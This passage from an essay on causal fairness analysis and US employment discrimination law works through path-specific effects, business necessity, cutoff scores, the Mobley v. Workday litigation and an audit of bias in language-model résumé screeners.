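| Pathway | Legal position | In the set? | Points carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group → shortlist | Disparate treatment, with no necessity defence | No | 0 |
| Group → certificate → shortlist | Job related, if the court accepts the evidence | Yes | 8 |
| Group → postcode → shortlist | No accepted justification | No | 8 |

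The employer can block the postcode pathway by giving every applicant the average postcode contribution. Half of all applicants live in the favoured postcode, which contributes 0.20, so the average is 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10.

score = 0.10 + 0.40 × T + 0.10

Every certificate holder now has a score of 0.60 and everyone else 0.20. The shortlisting rates are 44% for A and 36% for B, a ratio of 0.82, and the employer still expects to shortlist 800 people. Deleting the postcode and retraining the model would give a slightly different result. Because certificate holders are more likely to come from A, and so to live in the favoured postcode, the retrained model would attribute part of the postcode's effect to the certificate. The scores would be about 0.61 and 0.19, and the gap between A and B would be 8.3 points instead of 8.

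*Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (Traag and Waltman, 2022) labels single arrows in a causal diagram rather than whole pathways. It calls an arrow a bias if the effect it represents is unjustified, and a causal effect a disparity if any arrow along the way is a bias. On this account, Duke Power's hiring had a diploma bias, which produced a racial disparity.

An employer whose legal defence proves that the certificate is job related has justified the arrow from the certificate to the shortlist, but not the arrow from group to the certificate. In the earlier example, where the training college turned away people from B, Traag and Waltman would still call the shortlist unfair, even though the employer would probably not be liable. A pathway can therefore belong in the business necessity set even if it begins with someone else's discrimination.

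In a 2023 version of *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim place the two legal doctrines at the ends of a spectrum. Disparate treatment forbids any direct effect, disparate impact in its extreme form forbids any effect at all, and business necessity determines where between them a case falls. This is a useful simplification, but disparate treatment can also occur through an entirely indirect effect, as when an employer chooses a postcode in order to exclude B.

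The simplest version of the set, which permits or bars all the mediators together, is also too coarse for the hiring example. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate the problem with a hypothetical judge in the Broward County case who allows the use of age, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, but not juvenile offences or gender. The indirect effect of 5.7 points then mixes permitted and barred mediators, and the spurious effect of 4 points mixes age, which is permitted, with gender, which is barred. In the early versions of their paper, they raise the problem of splitting these effects but don't solve it.

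Deciding whether a causal pathway is permitted also does not settle how large its effect may be. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022) warns that a developer could discriminate through a permitted pathway if its effect has no limit, and *Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes weak and strong forms of business necessity for this reason.

### When the pathways do not add up

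The 8 and 8 are tidy because the example is unusually simple. The certificate and the postcode do not affect each other, the amount each adds to the score does not depend on the other, and no background factor affects either.

Suppose instead that the training centre is in the favoured postcode. In both groups, 75% of the people who live there hold the certificate, compared with 25% of everyone else. The totals for certificates, postcodes and shortlisting are the same as before. But group now affects certificates only by affecting where people live, so 8 points go from postcode straight to shortlist and 8 go from postcode to certificate to shortlist. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) gives notation for mediators that affect each other. In that notation, the effect through the certificate alone is

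E[Y(T(A, P(B)), P(B))] − E[Y(B)]

This is one certificate rate minus another. The first is the rate if everyone lived where they would live if they were in B, but had the same chance of a certificate as someone in A living there. The second is the rate if everyone were in B. Here the difference is zero.

Researchers' definitions conflict on whether the longer route is allowed. Kilbertus and colleagues' sceptic would accept it, and so permit a gap of 8 points, because it passes through the certificate. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) defines indirect causal fairness as having no effect along any route through a "redlining attribute", such as a postcode, which would rule out the route and reduce the permitted gap to zero. A court that had accepted the certificate as job related would probably agree with the sceptic, since the employer's reason for using it does not depend on where people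 trained.

If the employer did want to remove all of the postcode's influence, it would have to let the model see the postcode and then subtract its effect:

score = 0.30 + 0.40 × T − 0.20 × P

A certificate holder would score 0.70 outside the favoured postcode and 0.50 inside it. The average would be 40% wherever people lived, and the group gap would disappear. Kilbertus and colleagues show that removing a feature's unresolved discrimination while keeping its resolved part can require giving the model the protected trait, which raises the issue of disparate treatment.

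The arrow might instead run from certificate to postcode, if certificate holders earn more and move to the favoured postcode. The split calculated from the same records would then be 8 points for the certificate alone, 1.75 for the route from certificate to postcode, and 6.25 for the postcode alone. Without dates, the records would not show which diagram is right.

Interaction between the inputs causes a different problem, because the effect of changing one then depends on the other. Suppose that, for the original applicants, a model scores everyone 0.20 and adds 0.50 only for people with both the certificate and the favoured postcode. The rates are 41% for A and 26% for B, a gap of 15 points. Moving from B's certificates to A's adds 3 points with B's postcodes and 7 with A's. Moving from B's postcodes to A's adds 8 points with B's certificates and 12 with A's. Starting from B, the separate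 effects are 3 and 8, and the other 4 points come only from changing both together. Both figures for the certificate are arithmetically correct, but an employer's expert would probably report 7 points and a plaintiff's expert 3.

### Effects that data cannot identify

An effect is identified if the data and the assumptions together allow only one value for it. Ignoring a background factor can lead to a badly wrong value. In an invented example from Nabi and Shpitser, an employer prefers men, and almost all the men have criminal convictions while almost none of the women do. The employer hires 5.95% of people with a conviction and 5.15% of people without one, so convictions seem to make little difference. If convictions were assigned at random, it would hire 3.5% of people with one and 12.5% of people without. An analyst can correct this error only if the data include everyone's sex.

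An unrecorded common cause of two mediators can make a path-specific effect impossible to identify. Suppose family wealth may pay for both training and housing, and the model rewards only people with both the certificate and the favoured postcode. To calculate the effect through the certificate, the analyst needs the share of people who would hold a certificate if they were in A and would also live in the favoured postcode if they were in B, but nobody is observed in both groups. If nothing hidden links the two mediators, the analyst can multiply 60% by 30% to get 18%. Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 30% given the records, and the effect through the certificate anywhere from −6 to +9 points.

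*Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025) proves the general point for a version of the standard fairness model with two mediators. The problem does not arise with the hiring example's original score because that score adds the two contributions. The analyst then needs only the separate totals for certificates and postcodes, and the effect through the certificate is still 8 points.

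Even without a hidden cause, there is a problem when the same variable lies on both a permitted and a barred route. Suppose postcode affects the certificate, and an analyst permits the route from postcode through the certificate to the shortlist but bars the direct route from postcode to the shortlist. The analyst then has to imagine each person having two postcodes at once, one for each route. Statisticians call such a variable a recanting witness. An additive score again avoids this problem, but many machine-learning models include interactions between variables.

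Nabi and Shpitser suggest three ways to deal with an effect that the data do not identify.

- The analyst can try to measure the missing cause. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) develops a method that uses recorded variables as stand-ins for it, such as parents' occupations for family wealth, though the stand-ins have to satisfy assumptions of their own.
- The developer can constrain a larger bundle of routes whose combined effect is identified. This works only if all the routes push in the same direction, since opposite effects could cancel. In the hiring example it would also remove the permitted 8 points along with the barred ones, which defeats the purpose of a business necessity set.
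- The analyst can calculate bounds, where a method exists.

They reject a fourth option, which other researchers had proposed, of deleting arrows from the diagram until the effect becomes identifiable. They call this "redefining success", because a model that is fair in the altered diagram may still discriminate in the real world. This objection seems right, and it would be especially damaging in court, where the opposing expert could restore the deleted arrows.

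### What an expert witness would have to defend

If its assumptions hold, the mediation formula gives the natural direct effect from ordinary data:

direct effect = sum over m and c of (E[Y | A, m, c] − E[Y | B, m, c]) × P(m | B, c) × P(c)

The formula compares the shortlisting rates of A and B among people with the same mediators m and background c. It then averages the differences, weighting them by how common those mediators are among people in B with that background, and by how common the background is among all applicants. An expert who used this formula, or a path-specific version of it, would have to defend the following claims.

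- "If this applicant were in the other group" has a definite meaning, and the people really in A have the outcomes they would have if someone had assigned them to A. Statisticians call this consistency.
- The diagram has its arrows in the right directions and omits none that exist. An arrow only says that an effect is possible, so the strong claims are in the missing arrows.
- Among people with the same recorded background, nothing unrecorded is linked to both group and the mediators, or to both group and the decision.
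- Nothing unrecorded influences both a mediator and the decision.
- For a path-specific effect, nothing unrecorded influences both a permitted mediator and a barred one, and no variable lies on both kinds of route. If either claim fails, the expert has to show that the score is additive.
- Both groups include people with every relevant combination of background and mediators, a condition called positivity. The hiring example satisfies it, since the smallest cell in its table has 120 applicants.
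- The records are accurate, and the people who applied are not a misleading sample of the people the expert wants to draw conclusions about.
- Any regression the expert fits has the right form. Nabi and Shpitser recommend an estimator of the direct effect that uses three models and remains reliable if any two of them are correct.
- The court has decided which pathways are permitted. An expert can explain the consequences of that decision but cannot derive it from data.

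Some of these claims are easier to defend about a model than about a human recruiter. A recruiter may notice an applicant's accent or clothes, which no database records but which may be linked to both the certificate and the decision. A model's score depends only on its inputs. If the expert has all of them, nothing hidden can influence both the certificate and the score, and the expert can read the score's formula instead of estimating it. The expert loses this advantage when studying how the certificate affects real success in the job.

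Even with software, an analysis still needs claims about how group relates to the certificate and the postcode, and these are as hard to defend as before. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) uses the standard fairness model, so it still assumes that nothing hidden links its groups of variables. An opposing expert in the hiring case would probably first raise the region where applicants grew up. If the employer had not recorded it, the effect of group through the certificate could be anything from zero to 8 points.

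## How much of a permitted gap a model may reproduce

A model could follow a permitted pathway and still give the certificate far more weight than it deserves. Suppose the employer in the hiring example gets better records of how people did in the job, and finds that success depends only on the certificate:

chance of success = 0.25 + 0.30 × T

If the employer hired every applicant, 43% of A and 37% of B would succeed, a gap of 6 points. The model adds 0.40 for a certificate instead of 0.30, so it produces a gap of 8 points through the certificate. The extra 2 points disadvantage group B without any basis in job performance, as do the 8 points that come through the postcode.

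### The equal-effect requirement

In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim propose a rule for how large a permitted effect may be. Earlier researchers had set the effects along barred pathways to zero and said nothing about the size of the others. Under the new rule, each permitted pathway has to meet this condition:

effect of group on the prediction = effect of group on the real outcome

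Both effects are measured along the same pathway. For the certificate, the effect on the real outcome is 0.2 × 0.30 = 6 percentage points. The employer can comply by using 0.25 + 0.30 × T as the score. The average score stays at 0.40, so a lottery would still shortlist 800 people. The shortlisting rates would be 43% for A and 37% for B, a ratio of 0.86.

Because the rule requires equality, a model that transmitted only 4 points would fail too. That makes sense as a condition on accurate prediction but not as a reading of Title VII, which sets no minimum disparity. Legally, it makes more sense to treat the real effect as the most a model may transmit.

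### Between statistical and predictive parity

The rule came out of an attempt to reconcile two definitions of fairness. One is demographic parity, which Plečko and Bareinboim call statistical parity. Applied to scores rather than selection rates, it requires the scores to have the same distribution in both groups. The other is predictive parity. If Ŷ is the prediction and Y is 1 for people who really succeed, it requires, for every value ŷ of the prediction,

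P(Y = 1 | A, Ŷ = ŷ) = P(Y = 1 | B, Ŷ = ŷ)

A model cannot satisfy both unless the real outcome is unrelated to group. The corrected score satisfies the second, since in both groups 55% of people who score 0.55 succeed. It fails the first because group A's average score is higher.

Plečko and Bareinboim split each kind of disparity into causal parts. For the gap in predictions, these are the direct, indirect and spurious effects, with the first two now averaged over the people who are really in B:

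direct = E[Ŷ(A, M(B)) | B] − E[Ŷ(B) | B]

indirect = E[Ŷ(A) | B] − E[Ŷ(A, M(B)) | B]

spurious = E[Ŷ(A) | A] − E[Ŷ(A) | B]

The calculation starts with the people who are actually in B. It first changes how the model treats their group, then gives them the mediator values they would have had in A, and finally replaces them with the people who are actually in A.

For predictive parity, they assume that there are no confounders. The difference in success between members of A and B with the same prediction ŷ is then

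[P(Y(A) = 1 | A, ŷ) − P(Y(B) = 1 | A, ŷ)] + [P(Y(B) = 1 | Ŷ(A) = ŷ) − P(Y(B) = 1 | Ŷ(B) = ŷ)]

The first bracket is the effect of group on real success among members of A with prediction ŷ. The second compares people who would get ŷ if they were in A with people who would get it if they were in B, using the chance of success each would have in B. A developer cannot change how group affects success, but can choose the score so that the second bracket cancels the first.

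The corrected score gives some applicants full credit for a certificate that being in A helped them get. Suppose a score of 0.55 means that the applicant has a certificate, and that anyone who would hold one in B would also hold one in A. A third of A's certificate holders would then lack one if they were in B. A's holders succeed 55% of the time but would succeed only 45% of the time if they were in B, so the first bracket is 10 points. The second is 45 − 55 = −10 points, and the sum is zero.

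The business necessity set determines where a model falls between the two definitions. An empty set requires every effect on the prediction to be zero, while a full set requires the prediction to reproduce every real effect. In the hiring example, the permitted gap is zero if the set is empty and 6 points if it contains the certificate. Adding the postcode would not raise the permitted gap, because where people live has no effect on their success.

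Plečko and Bareinboim tested this on the Broward County records. They imagined a court that allowed predictions of reoffending to reflect racial differences in age and gender, which they treated as confounders, but not the direct effect of race or its effect through criminal history. They compared actual reoffending with the predictions of Northpointe, the company whose software the county used, and with their own corrected predictions. The table shows how many percentage points each effect adds to the actual or predicted reoffending rate for non-white defendants.

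| Effect of race | Actual reoffending | Northpointe's predictions | Corrected predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (barred) | −0.1 | 6.0 | −0.7 |
| Indirect (barred) | 5.1 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| Spurious (permitted) | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

Northpointe's predictions fail on both barred effects. Even if the imaginary court had permitted the indirect effect, the predictions would have exceeded the real figure by nearly 3 points, much like the hiring model with its certificate. The researchers tried four sets of permitted effects. The set that permitted no effects came closest to statistical parity, while the set that permitted both indirect and spurious effects came closest to predictive parity and gave the most accurate predictions.

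The connection between predictive parity and equal effects is looser than the paper suggests. The original model in the hiring example satisfies predictive parity as defined above. Everyone who scores 0.70 has a certificate and lives in the favoured postcode, and 55% of them succeed in either group. The two groups also succeed at equal rates at every other score, yet the model produces a gap of 16 points where the real gap is 6. This is possible because predictive parity requires the groups to have the same success rate at each score, but doesn't require the score to match that rate. Predictive parity and equal effects coincide for the most accurate possible score, but a model can satisfy either one without the other.

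A model can also transmit the right amount for the wrong reason. Consider this score, which ignores the certificate:

score = 0.325 + 0.15 × P

The model's indirect effect is 0.15 × 0.4 = 6 points, which matches the real figure exactly. If an auditor treats all the mediators as one pathway, as the standard fairness model does, the AI model passes even though it ranks people by a postcode that has no bearing on their work. The auditor has to check the certificate and the postcode separately. Plečko and Bareinboim's procedure allows separate checks, but they warn that the number of pathways may become unmanageable in a large diagram.

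The last difficulty is sample size. With real data, an auditor tests whether the two effects differ by more than chance would explain, and the model passes if the test finds no significant difference. An employer usually has performance records only for people it hired. If it had records on 100 employees, half of them certificate holders, the estimate of 0.30 would have a standard error of about 0.09, so the test would probably not distinguish it from the model's 0.40. The fewer records an employer kept, the more easily its model would pass. Title VII puts the burden of persuasion on the employer at this stage, so a court should arguably require evidence that the effects are close, rather than accept a test that fails to show they differ.

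### What a cutoff adds

The corrected score satisfies the equal-effect requirement, but the employer still has to turn it into decisions. Suppose the employer drops the lottery and shortlists everyone who scores above 0.50. As with the original scores, only certificate holders are shortlisted. That selects 60% of one group and 40% of the other, so a 6-point difference in success becomes a 20-point difference in selection.

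*Mind the Gap*, a later paper by Plečko and Bareinboim, measures what the cutoff contributes. They define a person's margin complement as the decision minus the score:

M = 1(S ≥ t) − S

S is the score, t is the cutoff, and 1(S ≥ t) is 1 for people who reach the cutoff and 0 for everyone else. A certificate holder's margin complement is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, and everyone else's is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The group averages are

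A: 0.6 × 0.45 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.17

B: 0.4 × 0.45 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03

The difference is 14 points, and adding the 6 points already in the score gives 20.

The same addition works along each pathway. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that under the standard fairness model, the most accurate score reproduces exactly the real effect along the direct, indirect and spurious pathways. Any further disparity in the decisions must therefore come from the cutoff. In one of their examples, a company's recruiters have hired 49% of women and 51% of men. A model trained on those decisions gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man 0.51. With a cutoff of 0.5, the company hires all the men and none of the women, so a gap of 2 percentage points grows to 100.

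They distinguish two strengths of business necessity. In the table, "real effect" means the effect of group membership on the real outcome along the pathway.

| Status of the pathway | Effect on the score S | Effect on the margin complement M | Permitted gap in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the business necessity set | 0 | 0 | 0 points |
| Weak business necessity | Equal to the real effect | 0 | 6 points |
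| Strong business necessity | Equal to the real effect | Unconstrained | 20 points with this cutoff |

The names can be confusing, because strong necessity is the more lenient rule for the employer. "Strong" means that the reason for using the pathway is strong enough to excuse any disparity the cutoff adds.

Weak necessity is hard to satisfy with a cutoff. In the example, every possible cutoff shortlists everybody, only the certificate holders, or nobody, so the gap is either 20 points or zero. Even a gap of zero fails, because the cutoff's contribution would then be −6 points rather than zero. The employer could go back to the lottery, but only about 365 of the 800 people on its shortlist would succeed in the job. If the employer instead chose 800 certificate holders at random, 440 would succeed, though the gap would be 16 points. An employer could fairly object to losing about 75 good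 candidates to satisfy a statistical definition.

*Mind the Gap* applies the method to three sets of real records, each with an invented story about how an institution uses them.

The first set comes from an intensive care unit in Boston. Clinicians want to keep in the most acute unit the half of patients most likely to die in hospital or stay more than ten days. The direct effect of race made black patients less likely than white patients to be selected, and the cutoff increased this effect. The indirect and spurious effects, through factors such as diagnosis and age, made black patients more likely to be selected, and the cutoff increased those too. A single figure for the cutoff's contribution would have hidden that it increased effects in both directions.

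In the Broward County records, the cutoff contributed markedly along every pathway. The imaginary court had permitted the indirect and spurious effects without saying whether a cutoff could enlarge them, so nobody could tell whether the result was acceptable. The paper also reports that Northpointe's score had a "lower" indirect effect than actual reoffending, and treats this as no cause for concern. That seems to conflict with the paper's own definition, which requires the two effects to be equal. The word "lower" may also be a mistake about signs, because both papers write this effect as a negative number, and in the earlier paper Northpointe's was larger in absolute value.

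The third dataset is a census sample of government employees. In the hypothetical case, a department gives a starting bonus to anyone whose predicted chance of earning above the median is more than 50%. Sex directly affects who gets the bonus, and men are more likely to get it, partly because of existing pay differences and partly because of the cutoff. The investigators ask the department to remove only the part due to the cutoff. This is too lenient, because a direct effect of sex on pay is disparate treatment, and the definition of a barred pathway requires the part due to existing pay differences to be zero as well.

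### The law on cutoff scores

Employment law had a rule about cutoffs before the margin complement was defined. Under the Uniform Guidelines, in the *Code of Federal Regulations*, an employer should normally set a cutoff that is reasonable and consistent with "normal expectations of acceptable proficiency within the work force". A higher cutoff may be appropriate if the employer ranks applicants and those below it would have little or no chance of a job, but the employer should then consider how much adverse impact it causes.

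A cutoff can be unlawful even if the test is valid. Delaware's state police required applicants to pass the Alert, a multiple-choice test with 60 questions on reading and 100 on writing. Black applicants passed at a significantly lower rate than white applicants. Both sides agreed that the test measured skills troopers need, and Jordan (2004), the trial judge in *United States of America v. The State of Delaware*, found it valid and reliable. But he applied the minimum-qualifications standard from *Lanning* and ruled against the state. Applicants had to answer about 75% of the questions correctly, when a reasonable cutoff would have been between 66% and 70%. More than 4,500 people had applied for 269 jobs, so the state had to reject most of them, but it still had to justify its cutoff.

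This ruling comes close to the idea behind weak business necessity, because the judge accepted the feature but limited how the employer used it. However, he set the limit by asking how well a trooper has to read and write, not by comparing the racial gap in pass rates with a gap in job performance. A 68% cutoff would have been lawful even if it made the gap in selection much larger than any gap in performance. Under strong business necessity, the state could have kept its 75% cutoff.

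In the hiring example, a court applying the Third Circuit's *Lanning v. S.E. Pennsylvania Transp. Auth* (2002) would ask whether a 25% chance of success is too low. That is just above the 5% to 20% range in *Lanning*, so the employer would have a slightly harder case. It could keep all 20 points of the gap if it won, but if it lost, it could not require the certificate at all, even though 6 of those points matched a real difference in success.

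Other courts allow employers to look for more than the minimum. The Federalist Society's *The U.S. Department of Education and Two Court Decisions Probe the Limits* describes *Allen v. Entergy* (1999), in which the Eighth Circuit upheld a skills test that a power company used to decide whom to keep during layoffs. A psychologist had built the test from interviews with plant workers, and people with higher scores tended to get better performance ratings. A minimum standard would have helped this employer little, because it had to choose among people who were already doing the work and had a limited number of jobs left.

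*Lanning* suits an employer that can hire everyone above a certain standard, while *Entergy* suits one with a fixed number of places. Many employers that use AI to screen applicants are in the second position, because they receive far more applications than they can read. Their cutoff depends on how many people they can interview, so it will move from month to month even if the job does not change. They would find it hard to defend such a cutoff as the minimum qualification, though the Guidelines' exception for ranked applicants might help. The Office of Legal Counsel's reading of business necessity would remove almost all of the problem, since picking the highest scorers is plainly rational.

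### Whether the real outcome is a fair ceiling

The equal-effect requirement treats the real outcome as the measure of what is justified. This suits an employer, which needs people who can do the job now and usually had no part in the events that left B's applicants with fewer certificates. The Office of Legal Counsel makes a similar point about liability in general, quoting the Supreme Court on shielding businesses from lawsuits over "racial disparities they did not create".

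A lower ceiling would also make the predictions wrong. Suppose a regulator allowed only 3 of the 6 points. The employer could comply by halving the weight on the certificate, which gives a score of 0.325 + 0.15 × T. Certificate holders would then score 0.475, although 55% of them succeed, and everyone else would score 0.325, although only 25% of them do. Some certificate holders from group B would lose their places to people less likely to do the job well.

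The first objection to the ceiling is that it depends on outcomes employers may record with bias. If supervisors overrate certificate holders, the records might show a chance of success of 0.20 + 0.40 × T. This label bias would raise the ceiling from 6 points to 8, so the original model's use of the certificate would pass. The hiring example in *Mind the Gap* has a more basic version of this problem. Its "true outcome" is whether human recruiters hired someone, so the 2-point gap the model reproduces may itself be discrimination. An employer could not defend that gap by showing that its recruiters had already produced it.

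Even a perfectly recorded outcome can be a product of unfair treatment. Plečko and Bareinboim accept this, describing the indirect effect of race on actual reoffending as a sign of bias in the real world. They address it by leaving such a pathway out of the business necessity set. But a pathway must be either included or left out, so a court that thought part of an effect was legitimate would have to permit all of it or none, unless someone could divide the pathway further.

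Defenders of the ceiling can reasonably argue that an employer should not have to correct for everything that happened to its applicants before they applied, but that argument doesn't cover outcomes the employer helped to produce. Suppose the employer gives a mentor to every new employee with a certificate and to nobody else, and mentoring accounts for 10 of the 30 percentage points by which certificate holders are more likely to succeed. Only 4 of the 6 points then come from skills that people had when they applied. The records would still show 6, and a model that transmitted 6 would satisfy the equal-effect requirement exactly.

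The real effect is therefore more useful to a plaintiff than to an employer. A model that exceeds it enlarges a group difference beyond anything in the employer's own records, which is hard to justify unless business necessity is read very loosely. Staying within the real effect helps the employer much less, because the employer may still have to explain why the outcomes differ. In the mentoring case, the employer could also change the outcomes by giving everyone a mentor. If people without certificates benefited just as much, the real gap would fall from 6 points to 4, and the permitted gap would fall with it.

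## Whether job-related and proxy signals can be separated in a learned model

The model in the hiring example adds two inputs together, so anyone can work out how much each one contributes to the gap. A model that reads whole résumés may respond to thousands of words and dates, many of which are evidence both of what a person can do and of which group they belong to. Before a court can ask whether such a model is job related, it has to decide whether to judge a single signal, the model's score, or everything the employer does between receiving an application and making an offer.

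### What counts as one practice

Under Title VII, a plaintiff normally has to show that a "particular employment practice" causes a disparity. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court considered how finely to divide a selection process. Connecticut required candidates for permanent jobs as welfare supervisors to pass a written test. About 54% of the black candidates passed, compared with 80% of the white candidates. The state then chose among those who had passed, and promoted 23% of all the black candidates and 14% of all the white ones.

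The state argued that this "bottom line" was a defence to any complaint about the test. The Court disagreed, five to four. The test had excluded some people before the later steps, and Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete as well as the group's share of the jobs. An employer whose model rejects too many applicants from group B therefore can't defend the model by favouring B at interview.

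Justice Lewis Powell pointed out in his *Teal* dissent that employers could avoid the ruling by combining the test with other factors in a single decision, so that nobody would fail the test itself. A predictive model combines factors in this way. Living outside the favoured postcode lowers an applicant's score by 0.20, but doesn't exclude anyone by itself. *Teal* fairly clearly lets a plaintiff challenge a model that screens people out before interview, but it is much less clear whether a plaintiff can challenge one feature inside the model.

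Congress added the exception for elements "not capable of separation for analysis" in 1991. Under the memorandum that courts may consult on the Act, they may also analyse "functionally-integrated" practices as one practice if they form part of the same test or standard. Its example is the height and weight minimums in *Dothard*, which were both meant to measure strength. A score that adds up a certificate and a postcode to predict success looks rather similar.

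The choice of unit affects both sides' chances. The first two rows of the table use the average contribution of the other feature for every applicant. The last column shows the correlation with success if the scores are accurate.

| What the plaintiff challenges | Shortlisted from A | Shortlisted from B | Ratio | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The certificate | 44% | 36% | 0.82 | 0.42 |
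| The postcode | 44% | 36% | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| The whole score | 48% | 32% | 0.67 | 0.47 |

Neither feature alone falls below the four-fifths threshold, but the whole score does, so the first step is easier for a plaintiff who challenges the whole score. A plaintiff challenging one feature could still rely on statistical significance, since a gap of 8 points among 2,000 applicants is more than three times its standard error. At the second step, however, the employer can defend the whole score with a correlation of 0.47, and the evidence for the certificate then helps justify the postcode too. If the plaintiff challenges only the postcode, the employer has to justify it separately. A careful plaintiff would probably challenge both the whole score and the postcode.

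It is unclear whether a model's elements are capable of separation. Someone with access to the model can delete a field, rerun the model on the same applicants and count who passes. Nobody can do that with a panel of interviewers, so in this sense a model is easier to separate than human judgement. But rerunning it doesn't always give a single answer. In the earlier model that rewards only the combination of certificate and postcode, the certificate accounts for either 3 points or 7. A plaintiff could reasonably argue that elements with no definite share of the disparity are inseparable. An employer would help her case by replying that its model is too complex to explain. However, she has to demonstrate inseparability to the court, which is hard without access to the model.

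### *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known American lawsuit over AI hiring tools has so far dealt with the system as a whole rather than its parts. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected for all of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

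Workday argued that Mobley had not identified a specific practice because its tools vary from employer to employer. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She held that using algorithmic tools to screen applicants was specific enough, since Mobley had plausibly alleged "a common component" that discriminates. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged at most that Workday knew of the disparity.

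A year later, in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over forty that they could join his age claim. She treated Workday's AI recommendation system as a "unified policy", even though employers can switch its features on and off. She excluded screening that merely applies criteria an employer has chosen, which she compared to sorting a spreadsheet. She said Workday could later present evidence that its system does not operate in a unified way. Lin did not rely on the exception for inseparable elements in either order. At these early stages Mobley only had to make plausible allegations, so he didn't have to show which signals caused the disparity.

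Lin ruled again on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she allowed claims under California's discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. California's strict definition of business necessity could therefore apply to applicants in other states. She also let one plaintiff argue proxy discrimination, alleging that the tools infer disability from medical leave or from "patterns consistent with treatment and recovery". Lin allowed these allegations because they fell within the amendments she had already permitted, and she did not decide whether the tools work that way.

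The plaintiffs now want to represent classes defined by race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this in November, saying that the three features in dispute came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them, according to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). One feature compares a résumé's skills with a job posting, one measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and one finds past applicants for recruiters. The hearing is in March 2027, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. The court has not yet considered whether any of the tools is job related.

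Even if Workday persuades the court to consider the three features one at a time, each may still mix job-related signals with proxies. The plaintiffs would need to test the tools to separate the two, and they have already lost one source of evidence, Workday's bias-testing data. In May 2026 a magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*.

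### An audit of résumé screeners

Researchers who build their own test résumés don't have this problem, because they know exactly what each one contains. For *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) generated 60,884 résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. They sampled gender, race, age, state and education from a US census survey, and estimated each person's years of experience from a long-running household survey. They drew first names to match gender and age, and surnames to match race. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé with fictional schools and employers.

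Four language models read the résumés as text. Four vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, read them as pictures, with and without a computer-generated photograph of the applicant. Each model gave every applicant a suitability score from 0 to 100. The researchers estimated the effects of gender and race on the scores along three routes. They counted effects through education and experience as business necessity, effects through name and state as proxy effects (which they call redlining), and any other effect as direct.

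The effect through qualifications can depend on whether the analyst changes them before or after the proxies, so Yu and colleagues calculate it both ways and take the average. In the combination-only model, the certificate would then account for ½ × (3 + 7) = 5 points and the postcode for ½ × (8 + 12) = 10, for the full total of 15. Averaging is a convention that offers a fair compromise between two experts, but nothing in Title VII suggests that a court should adopt it.

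Yu and colleagues found five patterns across 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected trait. A combination can fit more than one pattern.

| Pattern | How often it occurred |
|---|---|
| A direct effect, although the résumé does not state the trait | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancel, leaving no clear overall gap | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
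| An effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored male accountants 1.1 points higher than female ones overall. The researchers split this gap into a direct effect of 5.3 points in men's favour, 2.0 points in their favour through qualifications, and 6.2 points against them through names and states. An auditor who looked only at the overall gap would miss these partly offsetting effects.

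The researchers conclude from the first and most striking pattern that the models infer gender or race from the rest of the résumé and use it directly. That is hard to reconcile with their diagram. A text résumé in this dataset reflects the applicant's gender only through name, state, education and experience. If a model infers gender from a first name, the effect runs through the name, which is on the list of proxies. If those four things were fully recorded, the direct effect on a text résumé would have to be zero.

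The "direct" effect probably isn't zero because the researchers used coarse categories to keep their estimates stable. They sorted first names by whether they are typically male, typically female or neutral, and by the age group they suggest. They grouped the states into four regions and reduced seven levels of education to three. Any finer detail that a model responds to can end up in the direct effect. Some of that detail is a proxy, such as how masculine a name sounds within its category, and some is a qualification, such as having attended some college, which the lowest education level combines with only finishing high school. Few women have typically male names, so there is also little data for separating the effect of gender from that of names. This may be why the accountants' scores split into two large effects that nearly cancel.

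Photographs provide much better evidence, because a face is not on either list. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. When InternVL2-8B scored construction labourers, the direct effect favoured men by 0.1 points without photographs and by 7.4 points with them.

The three patterns with six cases each are weak evidence. The researchers treat an effect as real if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero, and testing 120 effects that were all zero would produce about six false positives. They also treat an effect as negligible whenever the interval includes zero, even if it is wide, as in one test on nurses where the interval for the direct effect ran from −3.7 to 2.1. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet checked their method on a model with a known bias. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier and several are small, so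 the figures provide little evidence about the screening tools employers use now.

### A mortgage gap split by race

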